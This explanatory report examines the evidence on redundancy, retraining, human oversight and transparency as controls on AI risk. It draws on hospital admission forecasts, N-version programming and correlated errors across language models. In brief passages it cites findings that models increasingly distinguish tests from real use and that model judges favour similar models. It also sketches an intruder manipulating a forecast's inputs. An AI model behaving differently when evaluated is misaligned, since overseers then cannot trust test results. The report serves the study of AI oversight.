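# Redundancy, updating, human oversight and transparency as controls on AI risk: what the evidence shows

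## The four controls, the three risks and what counts as evidence

Artificial intelligence systems make mistakes, attract attackers and can expose the organisations that run them to legal action. Governments, standards bodies and researchers therefore recommend controls, which are measures meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Four familiar controls are redundancy (backup or parallel systems), regular updating, human oversight and transparency. Engineers used spare components and software patches long before machine learning, but AI systems fail in some ways that other systems don't, so a control that works well elsewhere may not work on AI. A control may also reduce one kind of risk without reducing another.

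### Four controls in one hospital

In hospital emergency departments, for example, patients who need admission often wait hours for a bed, and a forecast made on arrival would let staff start looking for one earlier. Nover, Bai and colleagues tested such a forecast at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York (*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, 2025). They trained a model on visits from 2019 to 2023 and ran it on 46,912 visits from September and October 2024. For the same patients, 574 triage nurses, who assess people as they arrive, recorded their own yes-or-no predictions of admission. The study did not test the model in live use, but suppose a hospital reserved beds based on such a model's forecasts.

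Redundancy means having more than one component do or check the same job, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. The Mount Sinai model already has a little redundancy because it averages two programs, one that uses age, vital signs and medical history and another that uses the text of the triage note. In pairs of patients where one was admitted and the other went home, the average gave the admitted patient the higher score 89.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% and 86.2% for the two programs alone. A more cautious hospital would add a separately built model and refer cases to a person when the models disagree. This helps only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different patients.

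An update is any change to a deployed system, including its model weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions, safeguards and surrounding software. The hospital might refit its model every January on the past year's visits, because patients and medical practice change after the model is trained.

Human oversight means people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Here a bed manager looks at each forecast and can reject it before anyone holds a bed. However, people tend to follow automated recommendations even when they shouldn't.

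Transparency covers two different practices, explanation and disclosure. An explanation gives the user the reasons for a particular output. For example, the bed manager's screen might list the facts that most affected a forecast, which in the Mount Sinai data would often be medical history, age and the nurse's urgency score. Disclosure gives the public, customers or regulators information about the system, such as how often the hospital's forecasts are wrong.

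### How one fault becomes three risks

A technical failure occurs when the system gives a wrong output, or none, even though no one has attacked it. Security risk is the chance that someone deliberately makes the system misbehave, steals data from it or shuts it down. Legal risk is the chance that a court or regulator holds the organisation responsible for harm or for breaking a rule.

Suppose that a software change stops the triage notes from reaching the model. Nover and colleagues had their program treat missing text as an empty string, which is reasonable in a research study, but a live system built the same way would keep forecasting as if the nurse had written nothing. Its forecasts would get worse without setting off an alarm, which is a technical failure. Nover and colleagues also excluded visits with incomplete text, so their accuracy figures are little guide to how the model performs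 when text is missing.

An intruder who discovers that the model accepts blank or altered notes can use the same weakness to push chosen patients off the bed list. A very ill patient could then wait all night, and the family could sue and ask why nobody was checking the inputs. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 17.4% of intensive care patients whose admission was delayed died, compared with 12.9% of those admitted without delay, although the delay may not explain the whole difference.

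The four controls would act on this fault at different points. A second model fed by the same broken connection would not help. Repairing the connection ends the technical failure and may close the hole, but a patient affected last month can still sue. A bed manager may or may not notice that the forecasts look odd. The question "Does redundancy reduce AI risk?" is therefore too coarse to answer, as are the equivalent questions about the other controls.

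### Counting what a control does

The error rate is the share of cases that a system gets wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. In the hospital, a miss is an unflagged patient who needs admission, and a false alarm is a flagged patient who goes home. For a filter that screens out attacks, a miss is an attack that gets through, and a false alarm is a harmless request that the filter blocks.

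The Mount Sinai model produces a probability, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which it flags a patient. The table gives Nover and colleagues' results at four cutoffs. The nurses' counts are calculated from the rates in the same study, and the top row shows a deliberately naive rule for comparison.

| Forecasting rule | Misses | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict admission | 9,123 | 0 | 19.4% |
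| Triage nurses | about 3,200 | about 5,400 | 18.4% |
| Model, cutoff 10% | 516 | 16,026 | 35.3% |
| Model, cutoff 30% | 2,668 | 4,195 | 14.6% |
| Model, cutoff 50% | 4,986 | 1,230 | 13.3% |
| Model, cutoff 90% | 8,769 | 14 | 18.7% |

The nurses' error rate was only slightly lower than that of a rule that never predicts admission, but they identified about 5,900 of the 9,123 patients who needed a bed, while the rule identified none. The model with the lowest error rate in the table misses more than half of these patients. An accuracy figure is close to useless for deciding whether a system is safe without the number of misses and false alarms.

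A control acts on these counts in two ways. It corrects some of the original errors, leaving the rest in place, and it introduces errors that were not there before. So:

benefit = (original errors − original errors that remain) − errors the control adds

People tend to forget the last term. Nover and colleagues tried adding the nurse's yes or no as a vote alongside the model's. Accuracy fell from 86.7% for the model alone to 86.2% with the nurses, or about 250 more wrong forecasts over the two months, so by this measure the human contribution had a negative benefit. The same net figure could have come from votes that corrected 1,000 errors and created 1,250, or from votes that corrected almost none and created about 250. The result applies only to this crude method of combining the two. The study leaves open whether another method, such as having nurses review only doubtful cases, would do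 better.

Counting errors also treats every error as equally bad. Lowering the model's cutoff from 50% to 30% removes 2,318 misses and adds 2,965 false alarms, so total errors rise by 647. The change is still worth making if a miss does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false alarm (2,965 divided by 2,318). The data can't show how the two harms compare. That depends on how a delayed bed affects a sick patient, and on what happens to the people still waiting while staff hold a bed for someone who then goes home.

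### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Estimating a control's benefit requires knowing what would have happened without it. Types of evidence differ mainly in how well they show this.

Randomised trials give the best evidence of whether a control works. Researchers randomly assign patients, wards or users to have the control or go without it, so any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the control. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, cites the MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two people. One measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, so the researchers counted misses by what later happened to patients. But trials are slow, and each one tests a particular version of a system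 in a particular place. They are also too small to detect very rare disasters.

Field data, meaning records from ordinary use, cover more cases and more natural behaviour. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 134,891 past visits to a Canadian emergency department. Earlier studies had followed nurses as they worked, which produced Hawthorne effects, meaning that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. The weakness of field data is that they lack a like-for-like comparison. A hospital that adopts a control may be better run in other respects, or may have adopted it because things were going badly.

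A simulation on historical data runs old cases through a system to see what it would have predicted. This is easy to do, and most forecasting models get their first accuracy figures this way. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work mostly measured how well models separate patients who need admission from those who don't. They note that it neglected operational factors and calibration, which is whether about 30% of the patients with a 30% forecast do need admission. This kind of simulation cannot show what staff do when they see a forecast. The Mount Sinai study falls between field data and simulation, because it used current visits and nurses' real judgements, but Nover and colleagues did not measure bed use, staffing or cost.

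Laboratory experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, such as whether a reviewer sees a warning. They are good at showing that a cause has an effect, but poor at showing how large the effect is in a busy workplace. For tests of AI models, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to prepare, also finds that performance before release does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

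The ranking only partly applies to security, because one successful laboratory attack proves that a vulnerability exists, without a trial. A failed attack proves much less, since the next attacker may have more skill or time. Bengio and colleagues likewise point out that when testers play the part of attackers, known as red-teaming, finding no problem does not mean that the risk is low.

Incident reports show that a failure can happen and often how it unfolded, which makes them valuable for finding faults that nobody had thought of. They cannot be used to calculate how often failures occur, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong, and many failures go unnoticed or unreported.

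Proof that a procedure exists, such as a written policy, a named reviewer or a signature on a form, is the weakest kind of evidence. It shows that someone set the control up, but not that the control catches anything. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats human oversight as an effective way to regulate these systems. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that this claim is "asserted without evidence". They describe automated processes in which a person approves decisions only to meet a formal requirement, with no real room for judgement. Legal risk is again a partial exception. A regulator may ask to see the paperwork itself, so a document that prevents no errors might still have some legal value.

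### Many recommendations, few tests

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project led from MIT, identified 831 distinct controls, which it calls mitigations, in 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. It classed 295 as operational processes such as testing and monitoring, 248 as governance and oversight, 171 as transparency and accountability, and 101 as technical and security measures. The remaining 16 fitted none of these categories. All 13 documents recommend some form of transparency and some form of governance or oversight.

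Two documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries, so the totals partly reflect how finely each source divides its advice. "Governance and oversight" includes company boards, whistleblower protection and environmental reporting, so its total is a poor measure of how often anyone recommends that a person check a system's outputs. None of the 23 subcategories is named for redundancy or updating. Saeri and colleagues caution that the frequency of a mitigation does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

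The database has no matching count of tests. It records an identifier, a name and a description for each entry, and Saeri and colleagues state that their classification does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or interactions between measures. Yet they define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, so every entry counts as effective by definition, although their only evidence was that somebody had proposed it. Four of the 13 documents do not link their proposals to particular risks, which makes it hard to design a test. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in its earlier summary *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), also warns that the term "risk management" has become so loose that organisations can apply it to nearly anything they do about AI risk.

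Without a count, the available evidence is expert judgement. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in real use "remains limited", partly because there is so little incident reporting and monitoring. They judge that technical safeguards are useful and improving but not reliable in all contexts, and they find little evidence on how the same safeguards perform across different real uses. For example, twelve developers published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but there is still little outside assessment of whether they follow them, and no standard external audit exists.

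The United Nations panel came to much the same view in July 2026. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, which rarely measure real-world effectiveness, and it called the evidence that they work "thin". Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs. The agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report. Both also concentrate on general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, where the technology is newest and field data are scarcest. They concluded that good tests are missing, not that the controls fail. Researchers have had longer to run tests on narrower systems, such as those that read scans.

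## Running several models in parallel

Redundancy in an AI system usually takes one of three forms. In majority voting, several models answer the same case and the system returns the answer that more than half of them give. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, two models handle each case and the system fails only if both get it wrong. A backup provider takes over only when the main service stops responding.

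Voting requires software to compare answers, which is easy for yes-or-no forecasts and hard for pages of prose. One-out-of-two needs a safe response to disagreement, because two conflicting answers don't show which is right. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, since backup procedures let the crew land safely without it. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Many uses of AI have no such safe response. If two models disagree about whether a patient needs a bed, either answer can do harm.

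A backup provider is the least demanding of the three, because the system only has to notice that the main service is down.

### Backup against outages

Suppose two AI services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

Hardware designers have relied on this arithmetic for decades. They assume that components don't share design faults and fail mainly because each one degrades separately, as Eckhardt and Lee explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). The assumption is sometimes wrong even for hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

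For AI services, the obvious threat is a shared supplier. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of each service's downtime come from a cloud region that both rent. Both services go down whenever that region fails, so their joint downtime is at least 0.2%. Unrelated outages that happen to overlap bring it to about 0.21%, or 18 hours a year. The backup now cuts downtime by a factor of five instead of a hundred, and a third service in the same region would barely reduce it further.

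The switch between services can also cause downtime. If it fails one time in twenty when the main service goes down, it adds about 0.05%, five times as much as unrelated outages that hit both services at once. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an organisation learns more by asking what its two suppliers both depend on, and by practising the switch, than by comparing their advertised uptime.

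### Why models fail on the same cases

Wrong answers are harder to deal with than outages because they often look right and because some cases are difficult for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out how these difficult cases affect redundancy in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes the majority output.

Imagine a large pool of programs that different people might write for the same task. For each case x, let d(x) be the share of those programs that get it wrong, which is a measure of how difficult the case is. Now pick two programs at random. On case x, the chance that both are wrong is d(x) × d(x), because choosing one program has no effect on the choice of the other. To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over all the cases that arise in use:

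P(both wrong) = mean of d(x)² = (mean of d(x))² + variance of d(x)

The second step is the definition of variance. Someone who assumes that failures are independent would calculate only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The variance is the error in that calculation. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

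The same reasoning covers two components of different kinds. Let a(x) be the chance that component A fails on a case and b(x) the chance that component B does. Then:

P(both wrong) = mean of a(x) × mean of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this form to one AI model that writes code and another that checks it. A joint failure here is a flaw that the first model produces and the second misses.

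An example shows how large the covariance can be. Suppose that 95% of cases are easy, and a model gets 1% of them wrong. The other 5% are hard, and it gets half of them wrong. A second model has the same failure rates, and within each group the two fail independently. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| One model wrong | 95 | 250 | 345 (3.45%) |
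| Both models wrong | about 1 | 125 | 126 (1.26%) |
| Both wrong, by the independence formula | – | – | 12 (0.12%) |

Joint failures are about ten times as common as the independence formula predicts, and nearly all of them are hard cases. In this example, neither development team copied the other's work and the models need not share training data, so keeping the teams apart would not help. The result also depends on how often hard cases come up, and an attacker who can choose the cases will choose hard ones often.

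The second model is still useful here. It is right on 219 of the 345 cases the first model gets wrong, so a system with a safe response to disagreement would avoid almost two thirds of the first model's errors. Majority voting reduces errors much less. With three such models the error rate falls from 3.45% to 2.53%, whereas it would fall to 0.35% if their errors were independent. On a hard case each vote is a coin toss, and so is the majority of any odd number of votes, so adding voters can't bring the error rate below 2.5%.

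Adding models can even raise the error rate. If each model gets 60% of the hard cases wrong, the error rate is 3.95% for one model, 3.27% for three models voting and 3.41% for five. A very large group would get every hard case wrong, giving an error rate of 5%, which is worse than one model alone. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their own examples, where seven versions were better than any other number. In another, programs failed on average twice in 10,000 cases. If the failures were independent, five versions would bring the system below one failure in a billion, but with varying difficulty it took seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions of difficulty because nobody had yet measured one.

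The covariance can also be negative, in which case the models fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, who extended the theory in 1989, pointed out that developers who use deliberately different methods may find different cases hard. In the first example, if the 5% of cases that are hard for model A were easy for model B, and vice versa, each model would still fail 3.45% of the time, but both would fail on only 0.06% of cases, half the rate expected if their failures were independent.

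Developers can also lose diversity between versions as they debug them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this process. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may also become more alike, so a pair of versions can improve by less than each one does individually.

### Two experiments with one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided, from fifteen mostly geometric conditions, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A run counted as a failure if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that earlier researchers had tested heavily.

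The 27 programs were very reliable. In a million tests, six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent (calculated from the statistic the paper reports). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. This kind of shortcut occurs to many people independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence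 theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, and cost has always been a large part of the case against this method. AI coding agents, which write and test software from instructions, remove most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used 23 models, run through five agent tools, to write the program in three languages each. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the next million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

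Most of the shared failures had one cause. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle through all three points. For a long, thin triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the programs gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent tools.

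Ron and colleagues then took majority votes within all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures. It does little damage in a trio because two sound programs outvote it. Voting helps less when programs share a mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no trio failed more than 419 times. If those eighteen all fail on the same 419 tests, then 5,406 of the trios contain at least two of them, and the average trio should fail 131 times, which is exactly what Ron and colleagues measured. On this reading, voting removed almost every failure except those caused by the shared mistake.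 A single program has a 38% chance of containing that mistake, and a trio has a 31% chance of containing it at least twice.

### More problems, more models

Both experiments used one small specification, which is a narrow base for general conclusions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then counted a program, or a vote among programs, as correct on a problem only if it passed all the remaining tests.

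Single programs were correct 88% of the time, votes among three programs 90%, and votes among five 91%. Voting among three achieved 43% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs' errors were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these shares fell to 27% and 24%. The most reliable pair of models reached 97% reliability, but the stronger model in that pair reached 98% alone.

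The independence figure assumes that every test is equally hard. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from variation in difficulty, as in the worked example, rather than from any particular similarity between the models. This makes no difference to someone deciding whether to pay for five models, since real cases vary in difficulty too.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs can fail on different tests and still share a fault, so a small test set may make them look more different than they are.

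In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results, for one-out-of-two pairs. They took three contest problems and compared programs by 14 language models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier, before such models were in common use. They divided the average failure rate of single programs by the failure rate of pairs. On one problem, for programs that fail on average once in 10,000 tests, pairs would be 10,000 times as reliable as single programs if their failures were independent. Pairs of human programs were 168 times as reliable, pairs of AI programs about 3,300 times, and mixed pairs about 6,300 times.

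In some groups of programs for that problem, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. Human programs and model programs tended to fail different tests. On nearly three quarters of the tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models.

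These multiples call for some caution. They come from three simple problems, and on one of them human pairs did better than AI pairs among the most reliable programs. The calculation also counts a pair as successful whenever either program is right, which assumes that something downstream can tell which one is right. In one comparison, pairing human programs with those from weaker, freely downloadable models gave an improvement of more than 2.9 million times. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

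The studies differ on how much it helps to use different programming languages. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing AI programs in different languages, such as C++ and Java, helped a great deal. Nogueira and colleagues found only a small benefit, and in Ron and colleagues' experiment the circle mistake turned up in every language. The evidence from 224 problems deserves more weight than the evidence from three, so changing the language looks like a weak way to get independence.

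### When models give the same wrong answer

A vote can still produce the right answer even if several models are wrong, as long as they give different wrong answers, because no single wrong answer then gets a majority. So it matters whether models that fail on the same question also choose the same wrong answer.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, answering questions with more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong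 options are more tempting than others. But shared errors make a vote less reliable whether they come from tempting options or shared training.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same basic design. But models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An organisation that bought one as a backup for the other would have paid for two models that, for practical purposes, made the same mistakes.

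More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by luck. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

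similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. Among the popular models tested, the score rose with capability.

If this trend holds, better models make fewer mistakes, but redundancy removes a smaller share of those that remain. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that their stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The weaker ones shared simple faults, such as programs that ran too slowly, which the stronger ones avoided. The tasks may explain the different results, since choosing among a few fixed options is very different from writing a program, but nobody seems to have settled this.

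Shared errors also weaken a common alternative to voting, in which one model grades another's work, because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

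In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help".

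### Better than the average model, worse than the best

That conclusion seems to contradict Ron and colleagues, who found voting useful. Most of the conflict arises because the studies compare voting with different baselines.

| Study | Average single model or program | Best single model or program | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues, failures per million tests | 387 | 0 | 131 |
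| Nogueira and colleagues, share correct | 88% | 98% | 91% (votes among five) |
| Manrique and colleagues, share correct | about 75% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

In all three studies, the combination did better than its average member but worse than its best one. Manrique and colleagues' 15-model vote reduced wrong answers from about 25% for a typical member to 16%, a considerable benefit, but Gemini alone did better. Ron and colleagues' trios did better than the average program, but 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and any one of those would have been at least as good as any trio.

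Voting does better than the average model because it cancels mistakes that only a few models make. It does worse than the best model because every vote counts equally, so weaker models that share a wrong answer can outvote a stronger one that is right. Neither result always holds. The two Mount Sinai programs, which were similarly good but used different information, did slightly better when averaged than either did alone.

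Which comparison matters depends on whether the organisation can find out which model is best. For Colombian law, 305 questions were enough to show that Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant. A firm with a similar test set should choose the best model and save the cost of running the other fourteen. It should then check that choice on new questions, because the top-scoring model has usually had some luck.

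In the missile experiment, the acceptance test could not reliably identify the best program. All the programs had passed the same 200 tests. A program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the test could hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. Even the program with 10,469 failures in a million had about a one in eight chance of passing. When failures are this rare, picking one program is close to picking at random, so the fair comparison is between voting and the average program. Voting then reduces the risk from a bad pick. It is most valuable when a task is new, test data are scarce or a supplier may change a model without notice.

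### Choosing components that fail differently

Most of the studies agree that using a different model makes failures more independent than changing the prompt or running the same model again. In Nogueira and colleagues' three-way votes, each of the twelve models gained more when combined with other models than with copies of itself. The gain also depended on which models were combined. The two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59% of the gain expected if failures were independent, compared with 43% overall. For one pair of weak models, a five-way vote was worse than a single program.

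A check that involves no learning can differ more deeply from a model than a second model does. Ghanem argues that conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. In the hospital example, a one-line rule that rejects blank triage notes would catch the broken connection every time, however hard the patient's case was. But the rule wouldn't catch a misleading note, and a proof that a program meets its specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong. A person can also bring a different view, although Ghanem notes that someone who reads the model's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

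Organisations can also measure how often components fail together and use the results to choose between them. Ghanem suggests dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the components failed independently. A result of 1 means independence, and the pair of models in the worked example would score 10.6. The measurement needs cases with known answers, but not always many. A thousand cases like those in the example would contain about 13 joint failures, compared with one expected under independence. Components that fail as rarely as Knight and Leveson's programs would need far more cases.

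If there are no labelled cases for a task, comparing models' responses to other prompts may help estimate how often they will make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took 38 models' responses to ordinary chat prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart. Text with a similar structure compresses better together, and they adjusted for its length and the characters it uses. Pairs with less similar responses shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

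They then used the measure to choose groups of five models and compared these with equally capable groups. The chosen groups' majority answers were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and were correct slightly more often. When at least four of the five models had to agree before the system answered, the chosen groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they did answer. Removing about one wrong answer in ten is a modest gain, and Tieman and Markou think the models now available may be too similar to allow a much larger one.

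## Retraining a model as the world changes

Running several models in parallel gives little protection when the world changes, because models trained on the same years of records go out of date together. The usual remedy is to retrain the models on newer data. How well that works depends on what has changed and whether the model itself caused the change.

### Two kinds of drift

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes two forms of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. An emergency department might start to see more elderly patients, who are each as likely to need a bed as elderly patients were before. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. If the hospital opens a clinic that treats chest pain without admission, a patient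 with the same triage note is now less likely to need a bed.

Software can often detect covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, without waiting for outcomes. Repairing concept drift usually requires labelled data, meaning cases with known outcomes, which take time and money to collect.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model's probabilities can become badly wrong even while it still ranks patients correctly by risk. Suppose a model gives 100 children a 10% chance of admission and another 100 a 40% chance. At first the hospital admits 10 from the first group and 40 from the second, so the model's forecast of 50 beds is correct. Two years later, the hospital admits 15 and 52 from similar groups, so it needs 67 beds, but the model still forecasts 50.

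Yet the ranking score has hardly changed, at 71% (counting ties as half) compared with 70% before. This is the paired comparison on which the Mount Sinai model got 89.4%. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so an error that raises or lowers them all without changing their order doesn't affect it.

A nurse deciding which of two patients to see first only needs the forecasts to rank them correctly. A bed manager who adds up probabilities needs them to be calibrated, as does anyone who acts when a forecast passes a fixed cutoff.

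### From a small correction to a new model

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its forecasts. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and it fits a line to recent cases:

log-odds of corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of original forecast

Changing only a, the intercept, multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. In the example, multiplying the odds by 1.6 raises a 10% forecast to 15.1% and a 40% forecast to 51.6%, which gives a total of 66.7 beds. Changing b, the slope, helps when forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. A slope of 0.8 brings a 90% forecast down to 85% and a 10% forecast up to 15%. A more flexible version replaces the line with a curve.

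These corrections, known as recalibration, need relatively few recent cases because they estimate only a few numbers. But adjusting the intercept or the slope can't change the order of the patients as long as the slope, b, is positive. If a new treatment makes one disease less dangerous but not the others, the model needs full retraining to rank patients with that disease lower.

### Five years at a children's hospital

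Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, tested how often full retraining is worthwhile. They used 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. They used the first year only to build the model, then replayed the next five years in date order under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none.

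Their main measure was the daily bed error. Each day they added up the patients' probabilities of admission, so three children with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds. They took the difference between this total and the number of children the hospital admitted, ignoring whether the total was too high or too low, and averaged the differences over days.

| Retraining schedule | Ranking score | Mean daily bed error |
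|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 84.3% | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 84.3% | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 84.4% | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 84.1% | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 84.2% | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 83.7% | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 83.1% | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 84.3% | 5.86 |
| Never | 82.2% | 7.69 |

Retraining fortnightly or monthly did not differ significantly from retraining weekly in bed error, but every longer interval was significantly worse. Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining "non-inferior", which is a little strong, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Still, a gap of 0.16 beds a day would hardly matter to a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department.

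The never-updated model became much less accurate late in the five years, which the five-year averages don't show. In the first half of 2024 it forecast too few admissions, with an error of 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.79 for the model updated weekly. Its inputs and the relationship between admission and facts such as triage priority had changed markedly from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest wave of Covid-19.

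The ranking score was a much weaker warning sign. For the never-updated model, it fell from 85.2% in 2019 to 79.9% in 2024, while the bed error almost quadrupled. Retraining every three years gave the same ranking score as retraining every week, but more than twice the bed error. Plain accuracy was no better as a guide, since it was 84.6% with weekly retraining and between 84.0% and 84.4% with intervals of six months to three years.

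The lowest bed errors look too small to be errors for single days. With 187 visits a day and the weekly model's average squared error of 0.113, chance alone should make the predicted daily total wrong by about 3.7 beds, even if every probability is right and one child's admission has no effect on another's. Williams and colleagues grouped their results by week, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out before averaging. If so, the never-updated model was still far worse in 2024, but by a factor closer to three than six.

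Retraining also did not address the error caused by swings in the number of visits, since a model fitted on last week's patients is little help if there are 50% more this week. Across quarters, the weekly model's error rose closely with the day-to-day volatility of visits. It was highest, at 5.01 beds, in the third quarter of 2021, when visits were most volatile.

The simulation used one hospital's historical records and the model influenced no decisions, so it does not show whether better forecasts would have found anyone a bed sooner. Each retraining took only about five minutes on four high-end processors. In live use, checking each new version would probably take more effort than retraining, because updates can introduce faults.

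### Three surgical models over ten years

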